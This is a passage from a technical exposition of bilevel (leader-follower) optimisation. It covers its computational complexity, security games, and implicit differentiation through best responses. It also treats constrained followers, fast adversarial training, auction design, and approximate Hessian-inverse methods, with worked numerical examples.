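Questions of this kind have the form "is there an x such that for every y some easily checked condition holds?" They make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. An NP question has only the "is there" part. Bolte and colleagues explain that nobody has proved the two levels differ, but there is a broad consensus that they do. If they do, some Σ₂ᵖ problems can't be solved by asking a single NP question, even with a machine that answers any NP question instantly.

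Their own reduction extends subset sum by one level. The question is whether some whole number in a given range is not the sum of any subset. For the numbers 1, 2 and 5 and the range from 2 to 5, the answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 4. For the range from 5 to 8, the answer is no. The leader picks a number S in the range by choosing its binary digits, and the follower looks for a subset that adds up to S by minimising a polynomial H. This polynomial is the squared gap between S and the subset's total, plus a penalty for including only a fraction of a number. H can reach zero exactly when some subset adds up to S.

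The leader's cost is −H, so its best choice is an S that the follower cannot reach. One more follower variable is a switch that sets the leader's cost to 1 if any of the leader's digits is not 0 or 1. The leader's lowest cost is then negative if the range contains an unreachable number and zero if it does not. Both polynomials have degree five, and every follower variable lies between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover the pessimistic convention or convex follower problems, because the switch relies on the optimistic convention and the follower's problem here is not convex.

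Jeroslow showed in 1985 that the problem with linear costs is complete for Σ₂ᵖ if each variable is 0 or 1, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) extended this to whole numbers of any size in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, settling a question that had been open for over 40 years. They also worked out how hard the problem is when the number of variables on one or both levels is fixed.

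| Variables | No restriction | Fixed number of leader variables | Fixed number of follower variables | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Whole numbers | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

In both rows, a small follower lowers the difficulty by a level, while a small leader with a large follower does not.

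### What worst-case results leave open

An NP-hardness proof shows that, unless P = NP, no method finds the exact optimum in polynomial time on every instance. A method with this guarantee must therefore assume something more about the problem. The proof does not show that typical instances are hard. The instances above encode logic puzzles, which a real toll road or training run may not contain.

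Security games show how much structure can help. DOBSS, a program by Paruchuri and co-authors, was central to the security system at Los Angeles airport. It handles several types of attacker, the case that Conitzer and Sandholm proved NP-hard. It uses a 0-or-1 variable for each action of each type instead of listing every combination of responses. Ten types with five actions each therefore need 50 such variables.

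Another obstacle is that ten guards can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, so a lottery over all of them is far too large to write down. But if the attacker strikes one target, both sides' payoffs depend only on the chance that a guard is there. When each guard can stand at any single target, the defender can achieve any set of 100 such chances that adds up to at most ten. The defender can therefore find the best set by solving one linear program per target, each with 100 variables. This method can fail if one patrol covers several targets, because some sets of chances may then be impossible to achieve. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, found the problem NP-hard in some of the settings they studied.

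*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* reports that in many security games the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. In those games the defender does not have to know whether the attacker has watched the patrols before striking.

*Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) considers a firm that must commit to a single assignment of its vehicles, without randomising. Because of the game's special structure, the two levels reduce to a single integer program. If the firm may randomise, a linear program is enough. In experiments, rounding that linear program's solution to a single assignment worked substantially better than its worst-case guarantee. Simpler rules of thumb came close to the optimum and ran orders of magnitude faster.

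Machine learning problems rarely have such convenient structure, and their followers can have millions of variables. Researchers in this field mostly use gradient methods, which seek only a stationary point of F. When F is smooth, the hardness results for exact optima do not rule out finding one, although lower bounds on the number of steps apply to gradient methods too. The stationary point may also be a poor one, like x = 0 in Prokopyev and Ralphs's example. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) studies a risk-averse leader and follower with random rewards. The paper proves the problem NP-hard, then gives a formulation for solvers such as Gurobi that covers one particular risk measure. Its gradient method applies more widely, wherever the follower's response is smooth and one can compute and differentiate it.

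## How can one differentiate through a best response?

Gradient methods need the gradient of F, but F depends on y*(x), and a follower's best response rarely has a formula. In the duopoly, firm 1 could solve for its rival's output and substitute it into its own profit. An engineer can't do this with a neural network's trained weights, because a computer finds them by running an algorithm. But the condition that defines a best response also determines its slope. Computing the slope takes only derivatives of g at the response the follower has already chosen.

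### One variable on each side

Suppose that g is strongly convex in y and that the follower has no constraints. The slope of g in y is then zero at y*(x), whatever x is. If the leader changes x slightly, the follower has to move y so that the slope returns to zero. Let c be the rate at which this slope changes with x while y stays fixed. Let h be the rate at which it changes with y, which is the curvature of g. The two effects must cancel:

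c + h · dy*/dx = 0, so dy*/dx = −c/h.

The response is large if the leader's choice disturbs the follower's slope a lot, or if g curves only weakly. Now let p be the slope of f in x with y fixed, and r the slope of f in y with x fixed. By the chain rule,

dF/dx = p + r · dy*/dx = p − rc/h.

Here p is the direct term and −rc/h is the response term.

The method works even when y*(x) has no elementary formula. Suppose the follower minimises e^y + ½y² − xy. Its best response solves e^y + y = x, which has no elementary solution for y in terms of x. But at x = 1, the solution is y = 0. There c = −1 and h = 2, so y rises half as fast as x. Moving x to 1.1 should raise y to about 0.05, and solving the equation numerically gives 0.0494.

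In the duopoly, the leader's cost is its profit with the sign reversed, f = −q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and the follower's is g = −q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). The slope of g in q₂ is q₁ + 2q₂ − 12, so c = 1, h = 2 and the response derivative is −½, as expected. The slopes of f in q₁ and q₂ are p = 2q₁ + q₂ − 12 and r = q₁.

| Outputs (q₁, q₂) | Direct term | Response term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | −½ × 4 = −2 | −2 |
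| (6, 3) | 3 | −½ × 6 = −3 | 0 |

These figures agree with the earlier ones for firm 1's profit, with the signs reversed because f is a cost. The gradient of −2 at (4, 4) means the firm should produce more. If it raises its output to 4.1, its profit rises from 16 to 16.195 once the rival has responded.

### Many variables

If the leader has m variables and the follower has n, the same argument works with matrices. H is the n-by-n Hessian of g in y. C is a table with n rows and m columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of g in yᵢ changes with xⱼ. D has the same shape as C and holds the unknown derivatives of the best response. The follower's n slopes must all stay at zero, so C + HD = 0 and D = −H⁻¹C. With p and r now standing for lists of slopes, the implicit gradient is

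∇F = p + Dᵀr = p − CᵀH⁻¹r.

The superscript T means that rows and columns change places. (The survey by Zhang and colleagues uses "implicit gradient" for the matrix D alone, and other papers use it for the whole of ∇F.)

The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which this calculation is valid. Hong gives a general form for n equations that involve x and n unknowns y. If the equations have continuous derivatives, and the matrix of their derivatives in y is invertible at a known solution, then near that solution the equations define y as a differentiable function of x. A matrix is invertible if linear equations with that matrix always have exactly one solution. Here the equations set the follower's slopes to zero, so the matrix is H, and strong convexity makes it invertible everywhere.

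The theorem is only local. If g has several minima, the formula describes how the minimum reached in training would shift, but not whether a different minimum is about to become the best one.

Strong convexity can fail even when the best response is unique and smooth. For example, if the follower minimises (y − x)⁴, it always chooses y = x, so the response derivative is 1. But the curvature and c are both zero at this minimum, so the formula gives 0/0.

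*Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of what software does in such a case. The leader chooses three numbers x to maximise the product x·y. The follower chooses y to minimise the fourth power of its distance from w(x), where w is the set of equations behind the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Since the follower always chooses y = w(x), the leader's objective is x·w(x). Its cubic terms cancel, leaving a quadratic with one stationary point. Gradient ascent on this quadratic behaved normally, but gradient ascent with implicit derivatives from cvxpylayers, a standard package, traced a tangled path resembling the Lorenz system's own. The package reported no error, so an engineer who did not know the right answer could have concluded that the problem was hard to optimise.

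### One linear solve instead of many

Computing D before applying the rest of the formula requires solving a system of n linear equations for each column, and D has one column for each of the leader's variables. This is impractical if the leader sets a separate weight for each of a million training examples.

The leader doesn't need D itself, only the product Dᵀr. It can first solve

Hv = r

for a single list v, and then compute ∇F = p − Cᵀv. The answer is the same, but there is now one solve however many variables the leader has.

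Each entry of v measures how much a push on one follower variable lowers the leader's cost. Adding a small multiple ε of yᵢ to the follower's cost pushes the follower and lowers the leader's cost by about ε times vᵢ. The column of C for xⱼ lists how hard xⱼ pushes each follower variable. Multiplying this column by v entry by entry, adding up the products and reversing the sign gives the response term for xⱼ.

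Suppose a model predicts a single number y and is trained on three examples with the values 0, 2 and 7. The leader sets a weight for each example, and the follower minimises the weighted sum of ½(y − value)². With all weights at 1, the follower chooses the average, 3, and the curvature is 3. If the validation loss is f = ½(y − 1.5)², its slope at y = 3 is r = 1.5, and dividing by the curvature gives v = 0.5. The entries of C are the slopes of the three examples' losses at y = 3, which are 3, 1 and −4. Multiplying them by −v gives the gradient of F, which is −1.5, −0.5 and 2. The leader should therefore raise the first two weights and lower the third, which belongs to the outlier. A fourth example would need one more multiplication but no new solve.

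Computing the gradient also doesn't require storing C. If v is held fixed, Cᵀv is the gradient with respect to x of a single number, the sum of the follower's slopes weighted by v, so ordinary automatic differentiation can compute it. *Implicit Bilevel Optimization* (Alesiani, 2023) relies on the same kind of product when a leader-follower problem serves as one layer of a neural network. With millions of follower variables, even one exact solve takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate it.

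### Followers with constraints

A constraint may keep the follower from reaching a point where the slope of g in y is zero. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the follower picks y between ½ and 1 to minimise g = (y − x)². If x is 0.2, it picks ½, where the slope is 0.6. The best response then doesn't satisfy the zero-slope condition, so differentiating that condition would give the wrong answer.

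The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, take its place. Suppose the constraints are linear and written as Ay ≤ b, with one row for each constraint. As in the linear programs of the previous section, every constraint has a multiplier λ, the follower's gain per unit of loosening. When g is convex in y, a choice y is a best response exactly when some multipliers satisfy four conditions together with it:

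- The gradient of g in y plus Aᵀλ is zero, so the constraints push back exactly as hard as g pulls.
- y satisfies every constraint.
- No multiplier is negative, because a constraint can only push the follower back into the permitted region.
- Each constraint has either a multiplier of zero or no slack.

A constraint is active when it has no slack. At x = 0.2, the lower limit is active and its multiplier is 0.6. For any x below ½, the multiplier is 1 − 2x.

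To differentiate these conditions, keep the active constraints, A₀y = b₀, and ignore the rest. The first condition and the active constraints must continue to hold as x changes. If L is the matrix of rates at which the multipliers change, this gives

HD + A₀ᵀL = −C and A₀D = 0.

The second equation restricts the follower to moving along its active constraints. If x also shifts the constraints, the right-hand side is no longer zero. The leader again needs only one solve, to find v and w such that Hv + A₀ᵀw = r and A₀v = 0, and the gradient is still p − Cᵀv.

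For example, suppose a follower wants to spend x₁ on one item and x₂ on another but has a budget of 1. It minimises ½(y₁ − x₁)² + ½(y₂ − x₂)² subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. At x = (1, 1) it spends ½ on each. Without the budget, raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise y₁ by 0.1 and leave y₂ unchanged. With the budget, the same change raises y₁ by 0.05 and lowers y₂ by 0.05, according to the equations.

Hong lists two conditions that make this calculation valid when g is strongly convex. The first is linear independence of the active constraints, meaning no row of A₀ is a combination of the others. If someone enters the budget twice by mistake, the two copies can share the multiplier in any proportion, so the equations no longer have a unique solution. Deleting the duplicate fixes this.

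The second condition is strict complementarity, which requires every active constraint to have a positive multiplier. A small change in x then cannot move the follower's best response off any active constraint, so the set of active constraints stays the same.

### What happens at a kink

In the example with y between ½ and 1, strict complementarity fails at x = ½, where the lower limit is still active but its multiplier, 1 − 2x, has reached zero. For smaller x, the follower stays at ½ and the response derivative is 0. For larger x, it picks y = x and the derivative is 1. The response is continuous at x = ½, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so it has a kink there and no derivative. The formula still gives a value at that point, 0 if we count the limit as active and 1 if we do not.

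The leader's optimum may lie on a kink, even though an arbitrary starting point is unlikely to. Suppose the leader minimises y − ½x. F then has slope −½ to the left of x = ½ and +½ to the right, so its minimum is at the kink. Gradient descent that starts at 0.48 and moves by one-tenth of the slope alternates between 0.53 and 0.48 forever. A program that stops only when the gradient is small will never stop, because the gradient is never close to zero.

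### Limits on each variable, and fast adversarial training

The KKT equations simplify when the only constraints are lower and upper limits on each follower variable, known as box constraints. A variable held firmly at a limit has a derivative of zero. The derivatives of the remaining variables follow the unconstrained formula, with H and C reduced to the rows and columns for those variables.

Hong describes a shorter recipe, which computes the unconstrained derivatives and replaces those of the variables at a limit with zero. This is exact only if H has no cross terms between variables at a limit and free ones. Suppose the follower minimises y₁² + y₁y₂ + y₂² − xy₁ with y₂ ≥ 0, and x is positive. It sets y₂ = 0 and y₁ = x/2, so the derivative of y₁ is ½. The shorter recipe gives the unconstrained derivative of ⅔, which is too large because it includes the effect of y₂ falling as x rises.

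An early use of the box formula at scale was in adversarial training, where the network's designer leads and a simulated attacker may change each pixel of a training image only within fixed limits. Finding a strong attack takes many steps, so the popular shortcut Fast-AT takes only one. It moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result to the limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* that this attack uses only the sign of the loss's slope with respect to each pixel. A small change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the response term is zero almost everywhere.

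Their alternative, Fast-BAT, uses the slopes themselves. The attacker minimises a linear approximation of its loss around a starting point, plus a quadratic penalty of strength s for moving away from that point. The solution is a single gradient step of size 1/s, clipped to the limits. The method then assumes that the attacker's loss has no curvature of its own, which is roughly true of piecewise-linear networks, so H is s times the identity matrix. Because H has no cross terms, the shorter recipe is exact, and the linear solve reduces to dividing by s and setting the entries for pixels at a limit to zero.

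The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the two attack sizes allow changes of up to 8 and 16. Fast-AT-GA adds a penalty to Fast-AT that keeps slopes consistent between nearby images.

| Method | Standard accuracy (8) | Robust accuracy (8) | Standard accuracy (16) | Robust accuracy (16) | Seconds per pass over the data |
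|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 21.8% | 23 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 75 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 48.8% | 68.2% | 27.7% | 61 |

Including the attacker's true curvature raised robust accuracy against the smaller attack only from 48.8% to 49.1% and took about a third more time, so ignoring it did little harm. It is less clear how much of the improvement over Fast-AT comes from the response term. Fast-BAT also changes the attack, and ordinary training against a two-step attack already reached 68.0% standard and 24.3% robust accuracy at the larger size. Zhang and colleagues also give the response term its own step size, and with their settings for the smaller attack, the term has only about half a percent of its weight in the formula.

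This problem may need only a small correction. If the attacker found the exact worst change to each image, the response term would vanish, as it does in min-max problems without constraints, because pixels at a limit would not move. Fast-BAT has a response term only because its one-step attacker solves a simplified problem.

### Many followers in equilibrium

When a leader has several followers, it has to differentiate their equilibrium as a whole and not one follower at a time. Suppose a third firm joins the duopoly, so that firm 1 leads and two rivals respond. Each rival's best response is (12 − q₁ − q)/2, where q is the other rival's output. If q stayed fixed, each rival would cut its output by ½ for each unit that firm 1 added, for a total cut of 1. But each rival also responds to the other's cut by producing a little more. In equilibrium each produces (12 − q₁)/3, so the total cut is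 only ⅔.

Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this for auctions in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*. The auctioneer leads by choosing the rules, and the bidders follow. In these auctions, winners pay what they bid, so bidders gain by bidding less than an item is worth to them. How much less depends on the rules and on the other bidders.

At an equilibrium without constraints, the slope of each bidder's cost in its own strategy is zero. Stacking all these slopes into one list V gives a single set of equations, V(x, y) = 0. The implicit function theorem applies as before, with the derivatives of V in place of those of the follower's gradient. If C now holds the derivatives of V in x, and J those in y, then

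∇F = p − Cᵀ(Jᵀ)⁻¹r.

For games, the counterpart of strong convexity is strong monotonicity. It requires that, for any two sets of strategies y and y′, the inner product of V(x, y′) − V(x, y) and y′ − y is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between y and y′. This guarantees a unique equilibrium and makes J invertible.

The transpose on J can matter when there is more than one follower. With one follower, J is a Hessian, which is symmetric, so the transpose makes no difference. With several, J need not be symmetric, because one bidder's strategy may affect another's incentives more than the reverse. For example, follower 1 might minimise ½(y₁ + y₂ − x)² while follower 2 minimises ½(y₂ − 1)². Follower 2 always picks y₂ = 1, so if the leader's cost is y₂, the leader's gradient is zero. Solving Jᵀv = r gives this answer, but solving Jv = r gives a gradient of −1, as though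 follower 2 reacted to follower 1. Ho and colleagues show that a natural way of avoiding second derivatives, which works for a single follower, makes this mistake when J is not symmetric.

Constraints enter through the same KKT equations, with J in place of H and a separate set of constraints for each bidder. Constraints can give F kinks, so the paper relaxes the test for a stationary point. A point passes if some weighted average of the gradients at nearby points is close to zero. The kink at x = ½ in the earlier example passes because the gradients −½ and +½ average to zero.

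Real auctions can have several equilibria or none. When there are several, the paper follows one of them. Training starts with the rules of a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and with bidders who bid their true values. The auctioneer then changes the rules in small steps. If the game is strongly monotone near each local equilibrium and the steps are small enough, the computed equilibrium moves smoothly along a single branch. The gradient is correct for that branch, but actual bidders might settle on another.

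In tests with two bidders, the learned auctions earned between 3% and 4% less than the benchmarks.

| Setting | Learned auction | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, similar bidders | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| One item, one bidder with higher values | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet, a learned truthful auction) |

These figures come from the paper's approximation to the implicit gradient, which reached higher revenue than the exact formula, and sooner. In the first setting, a first-price auction without a minimum price would earn 0.333, so the method found most of the possible improvement. But adding a minimum price of 0.5 to that auction earns the optimal 0.417, and the auctioneer only has to choose one number. The approach is more interesting for auctions of several items, where nobody has a general formula for the best rules.

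### Differentiating across kinks

Many neural networks use the function relu(t), which equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. It has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined, so software assigns it one, usually 0. This can produce false slopes. For example, relu(−t) + t − relu(t) is zero for every t, but a program that differentiates it term by term computes a slope of 1 at t = 0. Training works well in practice despite such errors, and Bolte and colleagues explain when implicit differentiation does too.

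A conservative Jacobian replaces the derivative with a set of permitted slopes at each point. Almost everywhere, the set can contain just the ordinary derivative. At a kink it may contain many values, including false ones like the 1 above. If x moves along any reasonably smooth path, multiplying each small movement by any permitted slope and summing must give the true change in the function. For the follower that picks y between ½ and 1, the set at x = ½ can be all numbers from 0 to 1.

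Their theorem extends the implicit function theorem to these sets. Suppose y*(x) changes at a bounded rate as x moves and solves a system of equations that may have kinks. Each permitted matrix of slopes for the system has a part A for x and a part B for y. If every permitted B is invertible, then the matrices −B⁻¹A are permitted slopes for y*(x). The usual formula therefore remains valid, and software may use any of the system's permitted slopes in it. The theorem can be applied to best responses under limits because they solve an equation with kinks, which states that taking a gradient step from the best response and clipping the result to the limits gives the best response again.

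One application is the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of each weight and so sets many weights to exactly zero. As the leader lowers the penalty, weights become nonzero one after another, and the solution has a kink each time. The theorem applies if the data columns for the nonzero weights, and for those about to become nonzero, are linearly independent. At a kink, each weight about to become nonzero gets a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 treats it as fixed at zero and 1 treats it as already nonzero. Earlier researchers had derived one formula with all these factors at 0 and another with them all at 1, and the theorem justifies both.

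Bolte and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with such slopes converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the path stays bounded and the functions belong to a broad class that covers nearly all of machine learning. For almost every starting point, F settles to a limit, and any point that the path keeps returning to is stationary in a generalised sense, meaning that some average of the gradients arbitrarily close to it is zero. In the example with its minimum at x = ½, x stops bouncing between 0.48 and 0.53 when the steps shrink, and settles at the kink.

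The theorem does not cover jumps, and an experiment in the paper shows why. The leader minimises (x₁ − y₁)² + 4(x₂ − y₂)², so it does best by matching the follower. The follower picks y₁ between 0 and 3 and y₂ between 0 and 5 to maximise (y₁ + y₂)(2 − 3x₁ + x₂). It picks (3, 5) if the second bracket is positive and (0, 0) if it is negative. The response derivative is zero in both regions, so the leader moves towards the follower's current position. But the bracket is −2 at (3, 5) and 2 at (0, 0), so each time the leader approaches the follower, it crosses the line where the bracket is zero and the follower jumps to the other corner. In the experiment, the leader's path settled into an endless loop, and the loop persisted in 20 slightly altered versions of the problem. On the line, the follower is indifferent, so an optimistic follower facing x = (1, 1) would also choose (1, 1) and bring the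 leader's cost to zero, but the gradient path keeps crossing the line without stopping there.

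## How is the implicit gradient computed when the follower has millions of parameters?

To compute its gradient, p − Cᵀv, the leader must first solve Hv = r for v. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) tuned a language model with 13,280,400 weights. Its Hessian, H, has about 176 trillion entries and would take up 705 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Solving the system directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the leader would have to solve it again after every step because H changes whenever x and y do.

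### Products in place of the matrix

A computer can multiply H by a list of numbers u without forming H. The product Hu is the rate at which the follower's slopes change as y moves in the direction u. As with Cᵀv, automatic differentiation only has to differentiate the weighted sum of the follower's slopes, this time with weights u and with respect to y. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Building H this way would take 13 million products, one for each column, so practical methods use a few dozen products or fewer to approximate v.

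A follower with two parameters is enough to compare these methods. Suppose it minimises

g(x, y) = y₁² + 0.05y₂² − x₁y₁ − x₂y₂,

and the leader's cost is y₁ + y₂. The Hessian is diag(2, 0.1), meaning that it has 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The follower chooses y₁ = x₁/2 and y₂ = 10x₂, so the true gradient of F is (0.5, 10). Here p is zero, r is (1, 1) and C is minus the identity matrix, so the gradient is v itself. The follower's cost curves steeply in y₁ and is nearly flat in y₂, and most of the gradient comes from the flat direction.

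The Neumann series extends the geometric series to matrices:

H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

The terms of the Neumann series shrink if the step size η times each curvature lies between 0 and 2. A program repeatedly multiplies the vector r by I − ηH, using one Hessian-vector product each time, then adds r and all the results and multiplies the total by η. With η = 0.5, the factor I − ηH is 0 in the steep direction, where the curvature is 2, so the first term is exact. In the flat direction, where the curvature is 0.1, the factor is 0.95, and N terms recover only 1 − 0.95ᴺ of the true value. A larger η would speed up the flat direction, but from η = 1 onwards the terms for the steep direction no longer shrink. The largest curvature therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines how many terms the leader needs.

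Keeping only the first term is the same as replacing H with a multiple of the identity matrix, here 2I, and requires no Hessian-vector products.

Conjugate gradient solves Hv = r by minimising ½vᵀHv − rᵀv, which has the same solution. It chooses each direction and step length so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. Without rounding errors, it needs at most as many steps as H has distinct curvatures, which is two in this example. In larger problems, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, whereas the number of Neumann terms grows with the ratio itself.

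| Method | Hessian-vector products | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | – | 0.5 | 10 |
| Multiple of the identity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 9 | 0.5 | 4.01 |
| Neumann series, 45 terms | 44 | 0.5 | 9.01 |
| Conjugate gradient, 1 step | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Conjugate gradient, 2 steps | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

If the leader's cost also has a direct term, a poor approximation can reverse the sign of its gradient. Suppose each unit of x₂ directly lowers the leader's cost by 3, so that the true slope in x₂ is 10 − 3 = 7 and the leader should lower x₂. With the identity shortcut, the estimated slope is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the leader keeps raising x₂ while F rises. Ten Neumann terms give a slope of 1.01, which is far too small but has the right sign.

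Conjugate gradient is not always more accurate than the Neumann series in practice. Lorraine and colleagues compared the two on a linear network small enough that they could compute the exact gradient. For an equal number of steps, conjugate gradient came closer to the true gradient in distance, but the Neumann series often gave a more accurate direction. On a deep network, they found conjugate gradient unstable. This may be because it assumes positive curvature in every direction, which a partly trained network may not have. If the flat curvature in the example were −0.1, the exact solve would give −10, which does not describe a best response because y is not at a minimum. Ten Neumann terms would give 6.3 and 45 terms would give 80, so a short series keeps the error moderate.

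Hong also lists WoodFisher, a shortcut that builds an approximate Hessian from sampled gradients. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, averages the matrices and adds a small multiple of the identity. It uses a standard formula to update the inverse one gradient at a time.

### Differentiating the training run

Unrolling avoids the linear solve. The follower usually looks for its best response by gradient descent. Each step is a differentiable function of x and y, so the leader can differentiate through the whole run like a very deep network. If Z is the matrix of derivatives of the current y with respect to x, one step of size η turns Z into (I − ηH)Z − ηC.

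In the example, Z starts at zero. After ten steps of size 0.5, the derivatives are 0.5 in the steep direction and 4.01 in the flat one. After 45 steps, they are 0.5 and 9.01. These values equal the Neumann values. On this quadratic, they do not depend on where the run starts, because H and C are the same everywhere. For general losses, Lorraine and colleagues prove that unrolling matches the Neumann series when the run starts at the best response.

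The unrolled gradient is exact for a follower that stops after K steps. At x = (1, 1), a follower that starts from zero and takes ten steps ends at (0.5, 4.01). If it would otherwise continue to (0.5, 10), the leader's gradient is biased. Grazzi and colleagues give error bounds that shrink geometrically with the number of steps for both approaches, but the bound for unrolling has an extra factor proportional to K. Early steps contribute to this error because the leader differentiates them at values of y far from the best response.

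The leader can compute an unrolled gradient in forward or backward mode. Forward mode updates Z alongside y, so its memory use does not grow with K. But Z has a column for each of the leader's variables, and each column requires its own Hessian-vector product at every step, which is feasible for seven hyperparameters but not for a million. Backward mode starts from r at the end of the run and works back to the beginning. Its computation barely depends on the number of leader variables, but it must store every intermediate y. For the language model above, each copy of y takes 53 megabytes, so a run of 10,000 steps requires over 500 gigabytes.

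Truncated unrolling saves memory by differentiating through only the follower's last few steps. If the follower in the example takes 1,000 steps and the leader differentiates through only the last ten, y is essentially exact, but the derivative in the flat direction is still 4.01.

| Method | Work for one gradient | Extra memory | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | One product per step | A few lists the size of y | Stopping early |
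| Neumann series, N terms | N − 1 products | Two lists the size of y | Flat directions missing from the sum |
| Multiple of the identity | None | Almost none | No curvature information |
| Unrolling K steps, forward | K products per leader variable | One list per leader variable | Unfinished training |
| Unrolling K steps, backward | About K products | K copies of y | Unfinished training |
| Unrolling, last k steps only | About k products | k copies of y | Omitted earlier steps |

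Grosse considers the two approaches largely interchangeable where both apply. His educated guess is that Neumann iterations behave much like unrolled gradient descent, though in 2022 he knew of no rigorous comparison. He expects conjugate gradient to be more efficient when the follower's loss is exact, and a Neumann series with sampled data when noise is the main difficulty.

Only unrolling can tune the settings of the training algorithm itself, such as its learning rate. The learning rate does not appear in the follower's objective g, so it does not affect the best response and its implicit gradient is zero. It does affect where a run of K steps ends, and unrolling differentiates through those steps.

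A third approach is to learn the best-response function. Grosse describes hypernetworks, which take hyperparameters as input and output the follower's weights. Once the hypernetwork is trained on slightly perturbed hyperparameters, ordinary backpropagation gives the leader's gradient without computing an inverse. But the full map is enormous, because even a linear one needs a coefficient for each pair of hyperparameter and weight. Self-tuning networks make it manageable by restricting the hyperparameters to rescaling the rows of each weight matrix.

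### How much accuracy the leader needs

Every approximate gradient has two sources of error. First, the follower has not quite reached y*(x), so the program evaluates p, r, C and H at the wrong point. Second, v does not quite solve the linear system. Grazzi and colleagues bound the error in the gradient by a constant times the first error plus a constant times the second.

The earlier one-weight tuning example shows the effect of stopping training early. In that example, a penalty of x = ½ brings the weight to 2, where the slope of F is zero. If training stops with the weight at 2.1 instead, then C = 2.1, r = 0.1 and H = 1.5, and the formula gives a slope of −0.14, so the leader would raise the penalty even though it was already right.

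Approximate gradients can still make steady progress. Suppose the gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, the leader takes a step of size α ≤ 1/L, and its gradient is wrong by at most b. Hong shows that

F(new x) ≤ F(x) − (α/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (α/2)b²,

where ‖∇F(x)‖ is the length of the true gradient. F is therefore certain to fall as long as the error is smaller than the gradient. Far from a stationary point the leader can be careless, but as the gradient shrinks it needs more Neumann terms or more training steps.

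In the two-parameter example without a direct term, F is linear, so we can compute the progress exactly. A small step of size α lowers F by about 100α with the true gradient, 40α with ten Neumann terms and 5α with the identity shortcut.

Warm starts cut the work further by reusing the previous y and v. Suppose x₂ rises from 1 to 1.01, which moves the best response from 10 to 10.1. A follower that restarts from zero takes 104 steps of size 0.5 to come within 0.05 of its new best response. One that continues from 10 takes 14. The same saving applies to v. If the leader adds ten steps to its old solution at each update instead of starting again, it recovers 92% of the flat direction after five updates, although each update is as cheap as a ten-term series. (When the follower has several best responses, the starting point also affects which one it reaches, a complication for later.)

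According to Grazzi and colleagues, methods that solve the linear system can work with a fixed number of inner steps per update if they use warm starts, while unrolling often needs many inner steps. Warm starts are not strictly necessary, since one analysis of cold starts guarantees a speed within a logarithmic factor of the speed with warm starts. That analysis assumes that the follower always starts within a fixed distance of its best response.

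### Why sampled curvature gives a biased inverse

With a large dataset, even one exact Hessian-vector product takes a lot of computation, so programs estimate it from a small random batch. Averaging the estimates over many batches gives the correct Hessian H, but averaging their inverses does not give the inverse of H. Suppose a batch gives a curvature of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average curvature is 1, so the correct inverse is 1, but the inverses of the two estimates are 2 and ⅔, which average 1.33. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove this error of one-third.

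The Neumann series avoids the inverse because it contains only sums and products, but each factor in a product needs its own independent batch. Suppose η = 1 and each batch gives h = 0.5 or h = 1.5 with equal probability. The mean of h is 1, so the correct value of (1 − ηh)² is zero. The product of two independent samples of 1 − ηh averages zero, but squaring a single sample always gives 0.25.

Hong and co-authors estimate the Neumann series by random sampling. They pick a random whole number q from 0 to t − 1, multiply r by q independently sampled factors and scale the result by t/L, where L now bounds the follower's largest curvature. On average, the result equals the sum of the first t terms of the series with step size 1/L. The remaining bias shrinks geometrically as t grows, so t has to grow only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. However, the estimate has more random variation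 because a single draw replaces the whole sum.

### Moving both players together

Training the follower almost to completion at every update wastes computation when the leader is far from its optimum. Single-loop methods avoid this by giving each player one step per update. In the two-timescale method of Hong and co-authors, the follower takes one sampled gradient step, and the leader then takes one using the estimator above. The leader's steps are much smaller, so the best response changes slowly enough for the follower to track it. When F is not convex, the recommended step sizes for a run of K updates are proportional to K^(−3/5) for the leader and K^(−2/5) for the follower. With 100,000 updates and constants of 1, these are 0.001 and 0.01.

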